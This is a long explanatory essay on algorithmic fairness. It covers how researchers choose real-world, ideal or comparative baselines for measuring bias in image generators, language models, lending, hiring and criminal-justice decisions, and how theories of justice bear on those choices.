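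Generators often fail even by the real-world baseline. In a 2023 study that the survey cites, the results for only 8 of 43 occupations were within 5 percent of the American workforce figures. Another study found that "engineer" produced about 10 percent women, compared with 25 percent of the engineers in the training data. The training data are a third possible baseline, useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model amplified a bias it learned. A generator that showed 20 percent women would have amplified the imbalance in those data, even if it exactly matched the workforce in the example.

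The survey found that researchers seldom justified their choice of target. Smith and colleagues apply this criticism to both kinds of target, because choosing to match the real world is also a judgment about what a generator should do. They want researchers to explain why they chose a target and what its drawbacks are. A generator could show equal numbers of men and women and still serve women badly, for instance by making every female construction worker a caricature.

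Most of the studies also measured the distance from a target without saying how much distance was acceptable. The survey calls this "target fairness" and reserves "threshold fairness" for tests with a rule for passing or failing. Without such a rule, a developer can present any reduction in a gap as success. The rule should also allow for chance. If 30 percent of a generator's pictures show women in the long run, a sample of 100 will usually include between 21 and 39 pictures of women. An auditor who saw 21 might conclude that the generator matched a workforce with 20 percent women.

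Developers who intervene have to decide what the right target is. One common method is to add words such as "female" to neutral prompts before they reach the generator. If the software adds "female" to half the requests for an engineer and "male" to the rest, the developer has chosen a target of 50 percent women. Other developers remove the gender direction from the numbers that represent the prompt, much as researchers once did with word embeddings.

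A target can be reasonable for one prompt and absurd for another. Google's Gemini became notorious for producing racially diverse Nazis. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer might want a typical engineer or just any engineer, but someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 means a member of a particular group at a particular time.

### Equal treatment that matches nobody

Language models can treat groups equally and still portray all of them very inaccurately. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) measures unequal treatment and inaccuracy separately. It defines "stereotype bias" as consistently linking a trait with one group, judged against an ideal of equal treatment, and "deviation bias" as a mismatch between the model's output and real-world figures.

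In the study, four models invented profiles of people, including each person's politics and religion. Some prompts stated the person's sex, race or generation, and others only suggested it through a name. The table shows how often two of the models described someone as conservative when the prompt stated the person's sex. The real-world figures are approximations calculated from the study's effect sizes.

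| | Men described as conservative | Women described as conservative |
|---|---|---|
| American reference data | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 70% | 18% |

GPT-4o mini treated men and women identically, so an auditor who looked only for a difference between them would find nothing wrong. But it described all of them as liberal, when only about 26 percent of men and 39 percent of women in the reference data were. Command R+ failed by both standards, because it gave men and women very different politics, which exaggerated a small real difference.

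A model that matched the reference data exactly would have no deviation bias. But it would describe women as liberal 13 percentage points more often than men, and an auditor who expected equal treatment could count that as a stereotype. Whether this difference does harm depends on the use. A researcher who wants a realistic set of imaginary voters needs it, but a chatbot that guesses a user's politics from her sex will often be wrong.

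Some results were far from any sensible baseline. For names meant to suggest a white person, GPT-4o mini described 80 percent of the people as Jewish and 4 percent as Christian. For names meant to suggest a Black person, it described 46 percent as Muslim. Each group had only 50 profiles, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues use real-world figures only to describe the models, and they note that those figures may reflect social inequities. Matching them is not necessarily desirable.

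### Benchmarks that reward ignoring differences

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for comparing models, can have an unstated baseline. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) examined 37 fairness benchmarks for language models. They checked whether a model could get a perfect score by never distinguishing between groups, and sorted the benchmarks by the kind of answer each required.

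A descriptive benchmark contains questions about the world as it is, and a normative one contains questions about the world as it should be. The researchers use "correlation" for benchmarks that don't specify which of these they are about, such as one that compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

| What the benchmark rewards | Descriptive | Normative | Correlation |
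|---|---|---|---|
| Treating groups alike | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Recognizing differences | 0 | 3 | 4 |

One more was ambiguous, and the total is 40 because some benchmarks have more than one part. The largest category, with 19, rewards equal treatment without specifying whether the output should describe the world or improve on it. A request for a picture of an engineer doesn't specify this either, so the two auditors at the start of this section could both have a reasonable case.

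The researchers then wrote eight benchmarks of their own, with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it does not. A descriptive question might ask which racial group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. A normative question might ask whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's share of an occupation. (Whether a model keeps these two kinds of question apart in its own answers is a separate issue.)

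They scored the models in two ways:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly picked out a group. B and C count its wrong answers to the questions where groups differ, and D and E count the times it picked out a group when it should have treated the groups alike. Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly picks one out in 200 of the 1,000 where it shouldn't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that always says the groups are the same has a difference awareness of zero.

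The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on two popular older benchmarks, with scores from 0.95 to 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general test of knowledge also had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness. All ten models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. However, the older benchmarks miss problems that the new ones detect, whichever model is tested.

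Telling the models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. This change is an improvement when scored by equal treatment but a new mistake when scored by employment figures.

The normative benchmarks require more caution than the descriptive ones. In one of them, the correct answer is that an assumption that fits a stereotype is more harmful than one that does not. A low score could therefore reflect either a misunderstanding of the question or a disagreement with the researchers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer other values. They advise users to choose benchmarks that suit their purpose and generally not to average the scores.

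### Why choose the real world?

Most researchers who test language models for bias assume that a model should treat groups equally. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) deliberately use the real world as the baseline instead. They study how models portray the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

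The researchers argue that the moral duty to treat people equally applies less strongly to countries. Governments pursue their own interests, and some cooperate more than others on a given issue. A diplomat who uses a model to anticipate a vote needs to know what each country is likely to do, so a model that treated all countries as behaving alike would be less useful. The researchers therefore define bias as the gap between a country's actual characteristics and how the model represents them.

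One of their five tests asks a model to vote as a country's representative on 66 resolutions that the Council did not adopt. If the country voted against a resolution and the model votes in favor, the country's score rises by 1. The opposite mistake lowers it by 1, and mistakes that involve abstentions count for half. A perfect imitation of the country's record would score 0. The researchers tested four older models:

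| Country | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |

All four models portrayed the three Western countries as more supportive of resolutions than they had been. An equal-treatment baseline could give a different verdict. A model that always voted in favor would treat the five countries identically, but its scores would be too high for every country that had ever voted against a resolution or abstained.

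Voting records provide a clear baseline for this test. A baseline is harder to find for another test, which asks models to choose the more "uncooperative" of two countries. The researchers built a ranking from the votes, giving 0.5 points for a vote in favor, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a vote against, and adjusting for how often a country had proposed resolutions of that kind. China came first or tied for first in five of the Council's eight functions. In six of the eight, all four models rated China as less cooperative than the ranking did.

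The ranking comes from real votes, but it also depends on choices about what counts as cooperation. Before the adjustment, a country with 40 votes in favor and 20 against scores 40 × 0.5 − 20 = 0, the same as a country that always abstained. If a vote against subtracted only half a point, the first country would score 10 and rank above the second. Someone could also object that voting for a resolution is not always cooperative. Choi and colleagues call the result a "pseudo" unbiased status because they accept that no fully objective one exists for such questions.

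A third test doesn't fit the researchers' own definition very well. They take resolutions that the Council adopted, ask the model to imagine that one country had vetoed each of them, and ask which country was most likely to have done so. Russia was the most common answer for three of the four models. The researchers count every such answer as bias against the country named, since no permanent member had actually voted against these resolutions. But the model has to name a country, and can only guess because the veto is imaginary. Russia came last in five of the eight functions in the researchers' ranking, so naming it often might be a realistic guess. A real-world baseline for this question would be how likely each country was to use its veto, not zero for all five.

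### Other models as the baseline

Many political questions have no voting record to consult and no agreed ideal answer. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) proposes comparing models with each other instead, by asking several models the same questions and measuring how far each model's answers are from the rest.

Two methods compared each model's answers with those of the other models. One turned every answer into a list of numbers, much like a word embedding, and calculated its average distance from the other models' answers. The other had a separate language model score each answer from 1 (neutral or direct) to 10 (strongly biased, evasive or censored). A model counted as relatively biased if its average was further from the others' than their usual variation could explain.

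The researchers asked eight chat systems 100 questions about topics that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, stood out from the others when used through DeepSeek's own website, but not when hosted by Amazon. No system stood out on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. Meta's chatbot similarly stood out on questions about Meta, but the openly available version of Llama 4, the model behind it, did not.

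These comparisons between two versions of one model are the most convincing part of the study. The difference between the versions suggests that the companies changed how the model behaved on their own services, and we can see that difference without deciding what a perfect answer would be.

The method can't show whether the majority is right. Arbabi and Kerschbaum point out that most of their comparison models came from Western companies and that a different set could have changed the result. The scale from 1 to 10 also reintroduces an ideal, because it assumes that a good answer is neutral and direct. A bias that all the models share would not appear. If seven image generators showed 10 percent women among engineers and an eighth showed 20 percent, the eighth would look biased, even though it was the only one that matched the workforce.

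## Should the ideal shape the prediction, the decision or neither?

A woman earns $40,000 because her employer underpays her. A bank's model gives her a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan on that income, and a 72 percent chance on the income she would have in a fair world. Suppose the bank wants to account for this injustice. It could use the 72 percent prediction instead of the 60 percent one. It could keep the 60 percent prediction and change its lending rule. Or it could change neither, if it decides that adjusting them toward an ideal is the wrong way to help her.

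### Predict the world as it is, then correct it

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, want to keep the ideal out of the prediction. They divide an automated decision into two tasks. The prediction task is to estimate a fact about a person, such as whether she will still be unemployed in six months. The decision task is to choose a distribution rule, which determines who gets how much of a resource given that estimate. Their argument goes roughly like this:

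1. A just rule distributes help according to facts about people, such as how much they need it.
2. The rule works only if the predictions get those facts right.
3. Injustice has caused some of those facts.
4. A prediction that hides the effects of injustice therefore sends help to the wrong people.

They conclude that predictions should describe the world accurately, injustice included, and that the rule should do the correcting.

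In their example, an employment agency gives training to jobseekers who are likely to stay unemployed. Because employers discriminate, women are more likely to stay unemployed than men with the same experience and education. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men would still be out of work after six months, and the agency has 600 training places. With accurate predictions, everyone who needs a place gets one. Demographic parity, whose ideal is equal rates of positive predictions, would require the model to pick 300 women and 300 men. At least 100 women who need training would miss out, and at least 100 places would go to men who would have found work anyway.

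Kuppler and colleagues think demographic parity makes sense when a resource rewards people for something they are responsible for, since nobody is responsible for being born male or female. But women may deserve more help from the agency because they are not responsible for the discrimination against them.

They do have a fairness standard for predictions, which is that everyone should have the same chance of a correct one. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee this, because it allows a model to be wrong more often about people who will stay unemployed than about people who will find work, as long as each error rate is the same for women and men. But their standard may be impossible to meet, because some people's futures are harder to predict than others'. In Hedden's example of the two rooms, a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads was likewise harder to predict than one with a 75 percent chance.

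The weakest part of the argument is that Kuppler and colleagues leave the correction to a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" after the prediction is made. An agency that cared mainly about its success rate could use the same accurate predictions to train the people most likely to find work, a group that includes more men than women.

### When people act directly on the score

The argument for building the ideal into the model is that many organizations have only a cutoff and no separate rule for correcting injustice. With the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, the patients with the highest scores qualified automatically, and doctors did little to correct the selection. If the people who use a score won't correct it, any injustice it reflects will pass into their decisions, and the developer may be the last person able to prevent this. Bothmann and colleagues' method trains and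 tests a model on data adjusted to represent a fair world, so the people using the score can't skip the correction.

The argument is stronger for image generators because a picture of an engineer is the finished product, so no later step can correct it with a distribution rule.

For a single yes-or-no decision, changing the prediction can have the same effect as changing the rule. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their predicted chance of repaying and approves those who score at least 70 percent. Adding 12 points to every woman's score approves the same people as lowering the cutoff for women to 58 percent. But if the bank leaves the scores alone, it can expect about 40 percent of women who score 60 percent to default, so it can set money aside, offer them smaller loans or ask a public fund to guarantee the debt. If it sees only their adjusted score of 72 percent, it will expect 28 percent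 to default.

An adjusted score can also do harm when someone uses it for another purpose. If a developer raised women's predicted chances of finding work to what they would be without discrimination, the scores might help women when an employer used them to choose staff, but women would lose training places if the employment agency used the same scores. This is a good reason to keep the unadjusted prediction available even when an adjusted score determines the decision.

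The hospital algorithm is also weaker support for adjusted scores than it first appears, because researchers improved it without having to imagine a fair world. They had it predict illness instead of cost, which made it a more accurate guide to patients' needs.

### Would it hold in a just world?

Both approaches are meant to bring decisions closer to an ideal, and they differ only in whether they change the prediction or the decision. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, question whether closeness to an ideal is a good guide at all.

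Fazelpour and Lipton use political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and judge the actual one, in John Rawls's phrase, "by the extent of the deviation from perfect justice". Non-ideal theorists start with injustices that people complain about, then ask what causes them and who should put them right. Fazelpour and Lipton consider most research on fair machine learning to be ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an equality they would expect in a fair world, measure how far a model is from it, and adjust the model to reduce the distance.

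Their case against using this distance as a guide has four main steps:

1. The same gap between the actual world and the ideal can have different causes.
2. Whether a policy helps depends on those causes and on the policy's later effects.
3. The size of the gap reveals neither of these.
4. Ideal theory usually assumes that nearly everyone does what justice requires, so it doesn't settle what one person should do when others have failed to.

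The idea of non-ideal theory as troubleshooting comes partly from the economist Amartya Sen, who contrasts it with looking only for a complete set of perfectly just arrangements. The philosopher Charles Mills argues that our picture of perfect justice determines what we recognize as unjust, so if it leaves out something important, we will overlook injustices of that kind.

They criticize the reasoning that if something would hold in a just world, we should bring it about now. This reasoning isn't valid in general, though it sometimes gives the right answer. For example, in a just world, no loan officer would refuse a woman because of her sex, and loan officers should stop doing so now.

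One problem is that a just world has no need for remedies. It would have no fund to compensate underpaid women, because nobody would have underpaid them, but that doesn't mean we should abolish such a fund today. Fazelpour and Lipton take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, the argument against affirmative action that colleges should ignore race now because a just society would ignore it. There may be other good arguments against affirmative action, but this one is not enough, because ignoring race may do nothing to undo the effects of past discrimination.

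Matching the ideal in one respect can also make other things worse. Lipton and two other researchers showed this with data from admissions to a graduate program in computer science. They studied methods that must admit men and women at equal rates without directly considering an applicant's sex. These methods rely on features that correlate with sex, such as an applicant's subfield, so they favor fields that attract many women, such as human-computer interaction, over fields that attract few, such as machine learning.

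With invented figures, suppose a department admits 15 percent of applicants in human-computer interaction and 30 percent in machine learning, and treats men and women alike within each field. If it can use only the applicant's field to equalize the overall rates, it has to admit 25 percent in both:

| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 80 | 12 | 20 |
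| Men, human-computer interaction | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Women, machine learning | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Men, machine learning | 180 | 54 | 45 |
| All women | 100 | 18 (18%) | 25 (25%) |
| All men | 200 | 57 (28.5%) | 50 (25%) |

The overall rates are now equal, but fewer women enter machine learning, where they were already scarce. Future applicants may also notice that women have a better chance if they avoid that field.

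The impossibility theorems illustrate the same problem, because meeting equalized odds can mean giving up calibration. Fazelpour and Lipton infer from this that one decision-maker can't bring about an ideal world just by changing predictions. Anyone who uses an ideal as a guide therefore also needs a way to decide which gaps matter most.

Knowing the cause of a gap can help with that decision. In American higher education, Asian and Black students are each represented at different rates from white students, and both gaps violate demographic parity. But the gap between Asian and white students appears to favor Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the gap between Black and white students comes from well-documented discrimination against Black students. A measure based only on the size of a gap does not capture this difference.

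A causal model of a fair world does better here, because it represents how a gap arose. Fazelpour and Lipton reply that such models usually explain how race or sex influences a prediction, but not what will happen after the decision or who is responsible. Employers, not the bank, underpaid the women. Calculating what the women would have earned under fair pay doesn't settle whether the bank should bear the cost of the difference.

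### Ideals as a way to find injustice

Fazelpour and Lipton want to keep ideals but, following Anderson, treat them as hypotheses about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if they don't work in practice. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly argues that fairness measures can alert people to discrimination, but that developers should never treat them as constraints a system has to satisfy. Kuppler and colleagues also want fairness measures to detect departures from how the world should be, without forcing the predictions to match that ideal.

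An ideal can help find unfairness because people don't always know that they have a complaint. A woman may not know what her male colleagues earn, but an auditor can compare her pay with an estimate of fair pay. Even troubleshooting needs some norm, such as equal pay for equal work, to identify unequal pay as a problem. But that norm doesn't have to describe a just world in full. We can know that an employer is wrong to underpay women without knowing how many women would be engineers if society were just.

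Decisions can also meet an ideal of equality between groups and still be unjust. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case. No comparison between groups would show anything wrong, though many prisoners would have good reason to complain. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, which needs its own justification.

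Similarly, hiring software could treat men and women equally and still be useless. Narayanan notes that vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether their products predict job performance. One tool that assesses video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

### When equal lending harms borrowers

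*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, uses a mathematical model of lending to show how an equality that sounds ideal can hurt the people it is meant to help. The model describes how a bank's decisions change borrowers' credit scores. As *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) explains, it uses the credit score as a proxy for financial well-being and assumes that we know how much a decision will change a person's score on average.

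*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simple version of these dynamics. A borrower who repays gains one point, a borrower who defaults loses one, and an applicant whom the bank refuses stays the same. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1.

A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the borrower has more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. If a default subtracted two points instead of one, the chance would have to be more than two-thirds.

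Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 percent chance and 50 have a 20 percent chance. The bank breaks even at 80 percent, so it would normally lend only to the first 20. The table shows what happens if demographic parity makes it approve more of the group, starting with the best risks:

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's scores |
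|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +0.16 |
| 50% | +0.28 |
| 80% | +0.10 |
| 100% | −0.02 |

Raising the share of the group that gets loans from 20 to 50 percent helps the group, because the new borrowers are too risky for the bank but will probably repay. At 80 percent, scores still rise, but by less than if the bank had ignored fairness. At 100 percent, the group ends up worse off than if nobody had received a loan.

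Parity is therefore harmful only if some of the additional borrowers are so likely to default that a loan lowers their expected score, and there are enough of them to outweigh the gains of the others. This is more likely if many people in the disadvantaged group have low scores. In the American credit data that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses, white people are spread almost evenly across ten score levels, but almost half of Black people are in the lowest two.

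According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, could also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline under realistic conditions. They conclude that predicting the effect of a fairness criterion requires a careful model of what happens afterward. With such a model, the bank can pursue good outcomes directly. In the example, the group would benefit most if the bank stopped at 50 percent.

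The model measures only a group's average score, and Liu and colleagues suggest that future work should also consider individuals. In the example, the average is highest when the bank approves 50 applicants, but about 11 of them would default and be worse off. The model also leaves a refused applicant's score unchanged, though someone who can't get a loan may lose a chance to improve their finances.

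### What later studies found

Demographic parity can also have good long-term effects. The same survey describes Hu and Chen's 2018 labor market model, in which employers must follow demographic parity when hiring for temporary jobs. Workers can then build a reputation that helps them in the permanent job market, where the rule doesn't apply.

Researchers now study this kind of feedback as "performative prediction", in which predictions change what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once people start using it. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites a finding that repeatedly enforcing parity can widen gaps between groups, sometimes more than ignoring fairness would. It proposes policies that prioritize improving people's scores, and proves that these policies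 keep the loss from requiring fairness small.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares two objectives in simulated lending. Under equal opportunity, 15 to 26 percent of each group never received a loan, and the disadvantaged group stopped applying. True positive rates stayed equal, but only among the shrinking number who still applied. Under equality of outcome, which rewards wealth created across a group, almost everyone received a loan at some point. *Simulating Eutopia* claims that this "finally refutes" Liu and colleagues' result about delayed harm. That is too strong, because they claimed only that parity can do harm under some conditions. Rewarding the wealth that loans create also resembles their advice to aim directly at good outcomes.

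Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy will turn out better for both the bank and its applicants. Before lending begins, the bank chooses a policy that minimizes

(1 − λ) × the bank's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to fairness. A higher λ normally costs the bank money at first. But loans can improve borrowers' finances, which makes them better customers when they return.

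One version of the analysis measures unfairness by the burden on the worse-off group, so raising λ, the weight on fairness, never lowers either group's approval rate. A policy with too little weight on fairness then does worse than a fairer one if approving disadvantaged applicants on whom the bank would just break even makes them, on average, less costly to the bank in the future than refusing them would. If unfairness instead means the difference between groups, the bank may reduce it by refusing more people in the advantaged group. For the fairer policy to do better, the bank's gains from the disadvantaged group must then outweigh its loss from those refusals.

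These results count applicants as better off when the bank refuses fewer of them, whether or not their finances improve. If the bank judges itself by accuracy, its performance can even improve when borrowers become less able to repay, because it is easy to make correct predictions about people who are almost certain to default.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and would instead judge decisions by their effect on people's welfare. In one of his examples, a company's algorithm passes over a Black employee for promotion because it predicts that she is likely to have children and will be less available outside regular hours. An economist finds no bias, since the algorithm maximizes profit as intended. Kasy would ask how the promotion decisions affect people's income and status, and give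 more weight to those who are worse off. This makes the ideal a standard for the results of decisions, but someone still has to estimate those results and choose the weights.

### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that reformers should look beyond the prediction and the decision. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines one decision in isolation. Under this approach, even a perfectly accurate risk score could perpetuate injustice. Suppose 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants would commit another crime if released, and past and present discrimination caused the difference. A court that detained exactly those 500 people would make no mistakes, but it would punish Black communities for conditions that injustice had created.

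The first step in Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", is to ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. The next is to look for reforms. Governments can reduce the differences before a decision is made, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, which Green cites as ways to reduce crime. They can also make an unfavorable decision less harmful. Several American jurisdictions have stopped detaining people accused of misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, with no increase in reoffending. Courts can also offer people at high risk support instead of jail.

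Green waits until the third step to ask whether an algorithm would help. Some states use algorithms to speed up clearing old criminal records. A risk score could also direct support to the people who need it most. With the invented figures above, the same accurate score that would send more Black defendants to jail would then direct more support to them. Kuppler and colleagues use accurate predictions in a similar way at the employment agency.

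College admissions are another of Green's examples. The dispute over affirmative action would matter less if Black and white children had equally good schools, or if people without a degree had more ways to live comfortably.

The impossibility theorems still hold under these reforms, but Green argues that the conflict between fairness measures would matter less if groups differed less and decisions did less harm. However, better schools take years to affect crime rates, and judges have to decide about defendants now. Green accepts that the usual fairness measures are appropriate where neither the differences between groups nor the consequences of the decision reflect a social hierarchy, but he doubts that this is common when the stakes are high.

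### Can language models tell "likely" from "should"?

Language models often have to make both predictions and decisions, such as which of two applicants an employer is likely to choose and which one the employer should choose. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models treat these as different questions.

The benchmark has 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, usually white men, and the other from a marginalized group. In one scenario, two applicants who differ only in race compete for an interview for a field service technician job. The researchers gave six models each scenario twice, asking once for the likely outcome and once for the right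 one. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as equal treatment or as favoring one of the two people. A human checked 720 of these classifications and agreed with 98.8 percent.

The main score is

separation = share of equal answers when deciding − share of equal answers when predicting.

A model scores highly if it predicts unequal treatment but recommends equal treatment. The table gives averages over the six areas, so small differences are due to rounding. The last column shows results without the instruction, explained below, that the model must choose one person.

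| Model | Equal when deciding | Equal when predicting | Separation | Separation without a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | 55 points | 72 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 18% | 52 points | 76 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 22% | 43 points | 67 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 26% | 42 points | 57 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% | 6 points | 13 points |
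| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | −14 points | 2 points |

GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment almost every time, even in areas with well-documented discrimination. A jobseeker who wanted to know how employers were likely to treat her would have learned little from it. These models' accuracy on BBQ, an older benchmark, ranges from 91 to 95 percent, so BBQ barely distinguishes them.

The score doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct. An answer counts as equal if the model declines to predict a difference, though declining may sometimes be reasonable caution. A prediction that the marginalized person will do better counts as unequal, whether or not it is realistic.

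The wording of the questions also affects separation. In 255 scenarios, mostly about hiring and housing, the question about the right outcome ended with an instruction to select one candidate, so a model could treat the two candidates equally only by declining to choose. All six models had higher separation without that instruction. In a smaller test with simpler prompts, removing the word "likely" from the question about the real world reduced GPT-OSS 120B's separation from 51 points to 6.

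When the models had to choose, they tended to pick whoever was listed first. Scores range from +1, if a model always favored the privileged person, to −1, if it always favored the marginalized one. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the privileged person listed first and −0.91 with the order reversed. The average of the two scores is about −0.11, a slight preference for the marginalized person. Half the difference between them, about 0.80, measures the effect of order. An auditor who tested only with the privileged person listed first would have concluded that the model strongly favored privileged applicants.

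The benchmark counts equal treatment as the right answer when qualifications are identical. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of justice would instead favor the marginalized person, and they say separation is meaningful either way. But a model that always predicts the privileged person will win and always recommends the marginalized one would have zero separation because it never gives an equal answer, even though it distinguishes the two questions perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 favored a different person in each of its two answers in 16 percent of scenarios, partly because of the order in which the two people appeared, and none of those scenarios raised its score.

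## Who decides what the ideal is, and what does the law choose?

Suppose an employment agency has 200 training places for 1,000 unemployed women and 1,000 unemployed men, and its software gives 60 percent of the places to women. We can't tell whether the software is biased until someone decides how the agency ought to share out the places. Theories of justice give different answers, and Kuppler and colleagues apply five such theories to decisions about helping jobseekers.

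### Five ways to share 200 places

The table turns each theory into a simple rule for the agency. The figures are invented.

| Principle | Rule for the 200 places | Who qualifies | Women's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has the same chance | 1,000 women, 1,000 men | 50% |
| Desert | The people with the longest work records | 70 women, 130 men | 35% |
| Sufficiency | A lottery among people below a minimum income | 180 women, 120 men | 60% |
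| Priority to the worst off | The poorest people | 140 women, 60 men | 70% |
| Equality of opportunity | The same chance for everyone likely to be out of work in six months | 400 women, 200 men | 67% |

The software's 60 percent is exactly right by the standard of sufficiency. It favors women by equality and desert, and men by priority and equality of opportunity.

The case for equality is that people have equal moral worth, so anyone who wants a larger share owes the others a reason. A common objection is that equality can require "leveling down". If one person has 1 unit and another has 10, strict equality favors taking 9 units from the richer person even if nobody else gets them. Priority avoids this because it gives weight to how badly off people are, not to the gaps between them. But it can let small gains for many comfortable people outweigh a large gain for one person in serious need.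 Sufficiency puts basic needs first, but someone has to choose the minimum, and the smallest gain below it counts for more than the largest gain above it.

Judging people by desert means holding them responsible for what they do, but a long work record also depends on luck and on how employers behaved. A woman may have a short record because employers discriminated against her or because she stayed home with a child. If society should make up for bad luck but not for people's own choices, the mother who stayed home might have no claim. Some philosophers would compensate her anyway, because raising children benefits society. Kuppler and colleagues also mention a version of desert that directs help to historically marginalized groups, which could raise women's share of the places from 35 percent to 100 percent.

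Formal equality of opportunity requires only that anyone can apply and that the best-qualified applicant wins. John Rawls's stronger version, "fair" equality of opportunity, also requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same chance of becoming qualified. Kuppler and colleagues note that this would take massive redistribution to offset the advantages that some families give their children.

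### Does the disagreement make an ideal arbitrary?

In the example, an auditor can change the verdict by picking a different theory, but only if women's share of the places falls within the table's range of 35 to 70 percent. Software that gave women 20 percent of the places would be biased against them by all five standards. The range itself depends on how we fill in each theory, as the two versions of desert show, and a theory based only on how people acquired what they have may set no target share at all.

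People can also give reasons for preferring one theory in a particular case. Training is meant to help people who can't find work, so a long work record seems a poor reason to give someone a place. It might be a better reason to give someone a larger pension.

Another response is to look for a fair way of choosing between theories. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own class, race, sex or talents. In *Justice After Identity* (2026), Neuman points out that not knowing who you are doesn't determine which principles you would choose. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that someone in this position has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the highest expected welfare. This person would choose a society in which two people have 1 and 10 units of welfare over one in which they have 4 and 5, because the average is 5.5 rather than 4.5. Rawls thought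 people would protect whoever is worst off, which favors 4 and 5.

Neuman suggests that a language model might come closer to being an impartial judge than any human, because it has learned from many moral traditions and has no class or sex of its own. But Neuman warns that a model's calm and inclusive answers may reflect only the texts and ratings that companies trained it on. Calling those answers unbiased would turn one historical morality into the standard for judging all others.

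### Is the world as it is a neutral baseline?

These disagreements can make an observed baseline look like the safe choice, since nobody has to settle what justice requires in order to count who repaid a loan. Neuman objects that every judgment of bias assumes some view of what people are entitled to. Applied to a bank, the argument goes like this:

1. The bank could match its repayment records, approve equal shares of men and women, or choose something in between.
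2. Each policy gives loans to different people.
3. The records may help predict the results of each policy, but they don't show which results the bank should prefer.
4. A bank that matches its records has therefore made a moral choice, just like a bank that departs from them.

This shows that both choices need a defense, though one defense may be better than the other. The bank, for example, can give the moral reason that lending to people who can't repay would hurt them, and people can argue about how much that should count.

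A defender of observed baselines can reply that anyone can check them. A bank's critics and its shareholders can count the same defaults and get the same total. Two economists may never agree on how many women would repay in a fair world, because they may disagree about which causes of the repayment gap are unjust.

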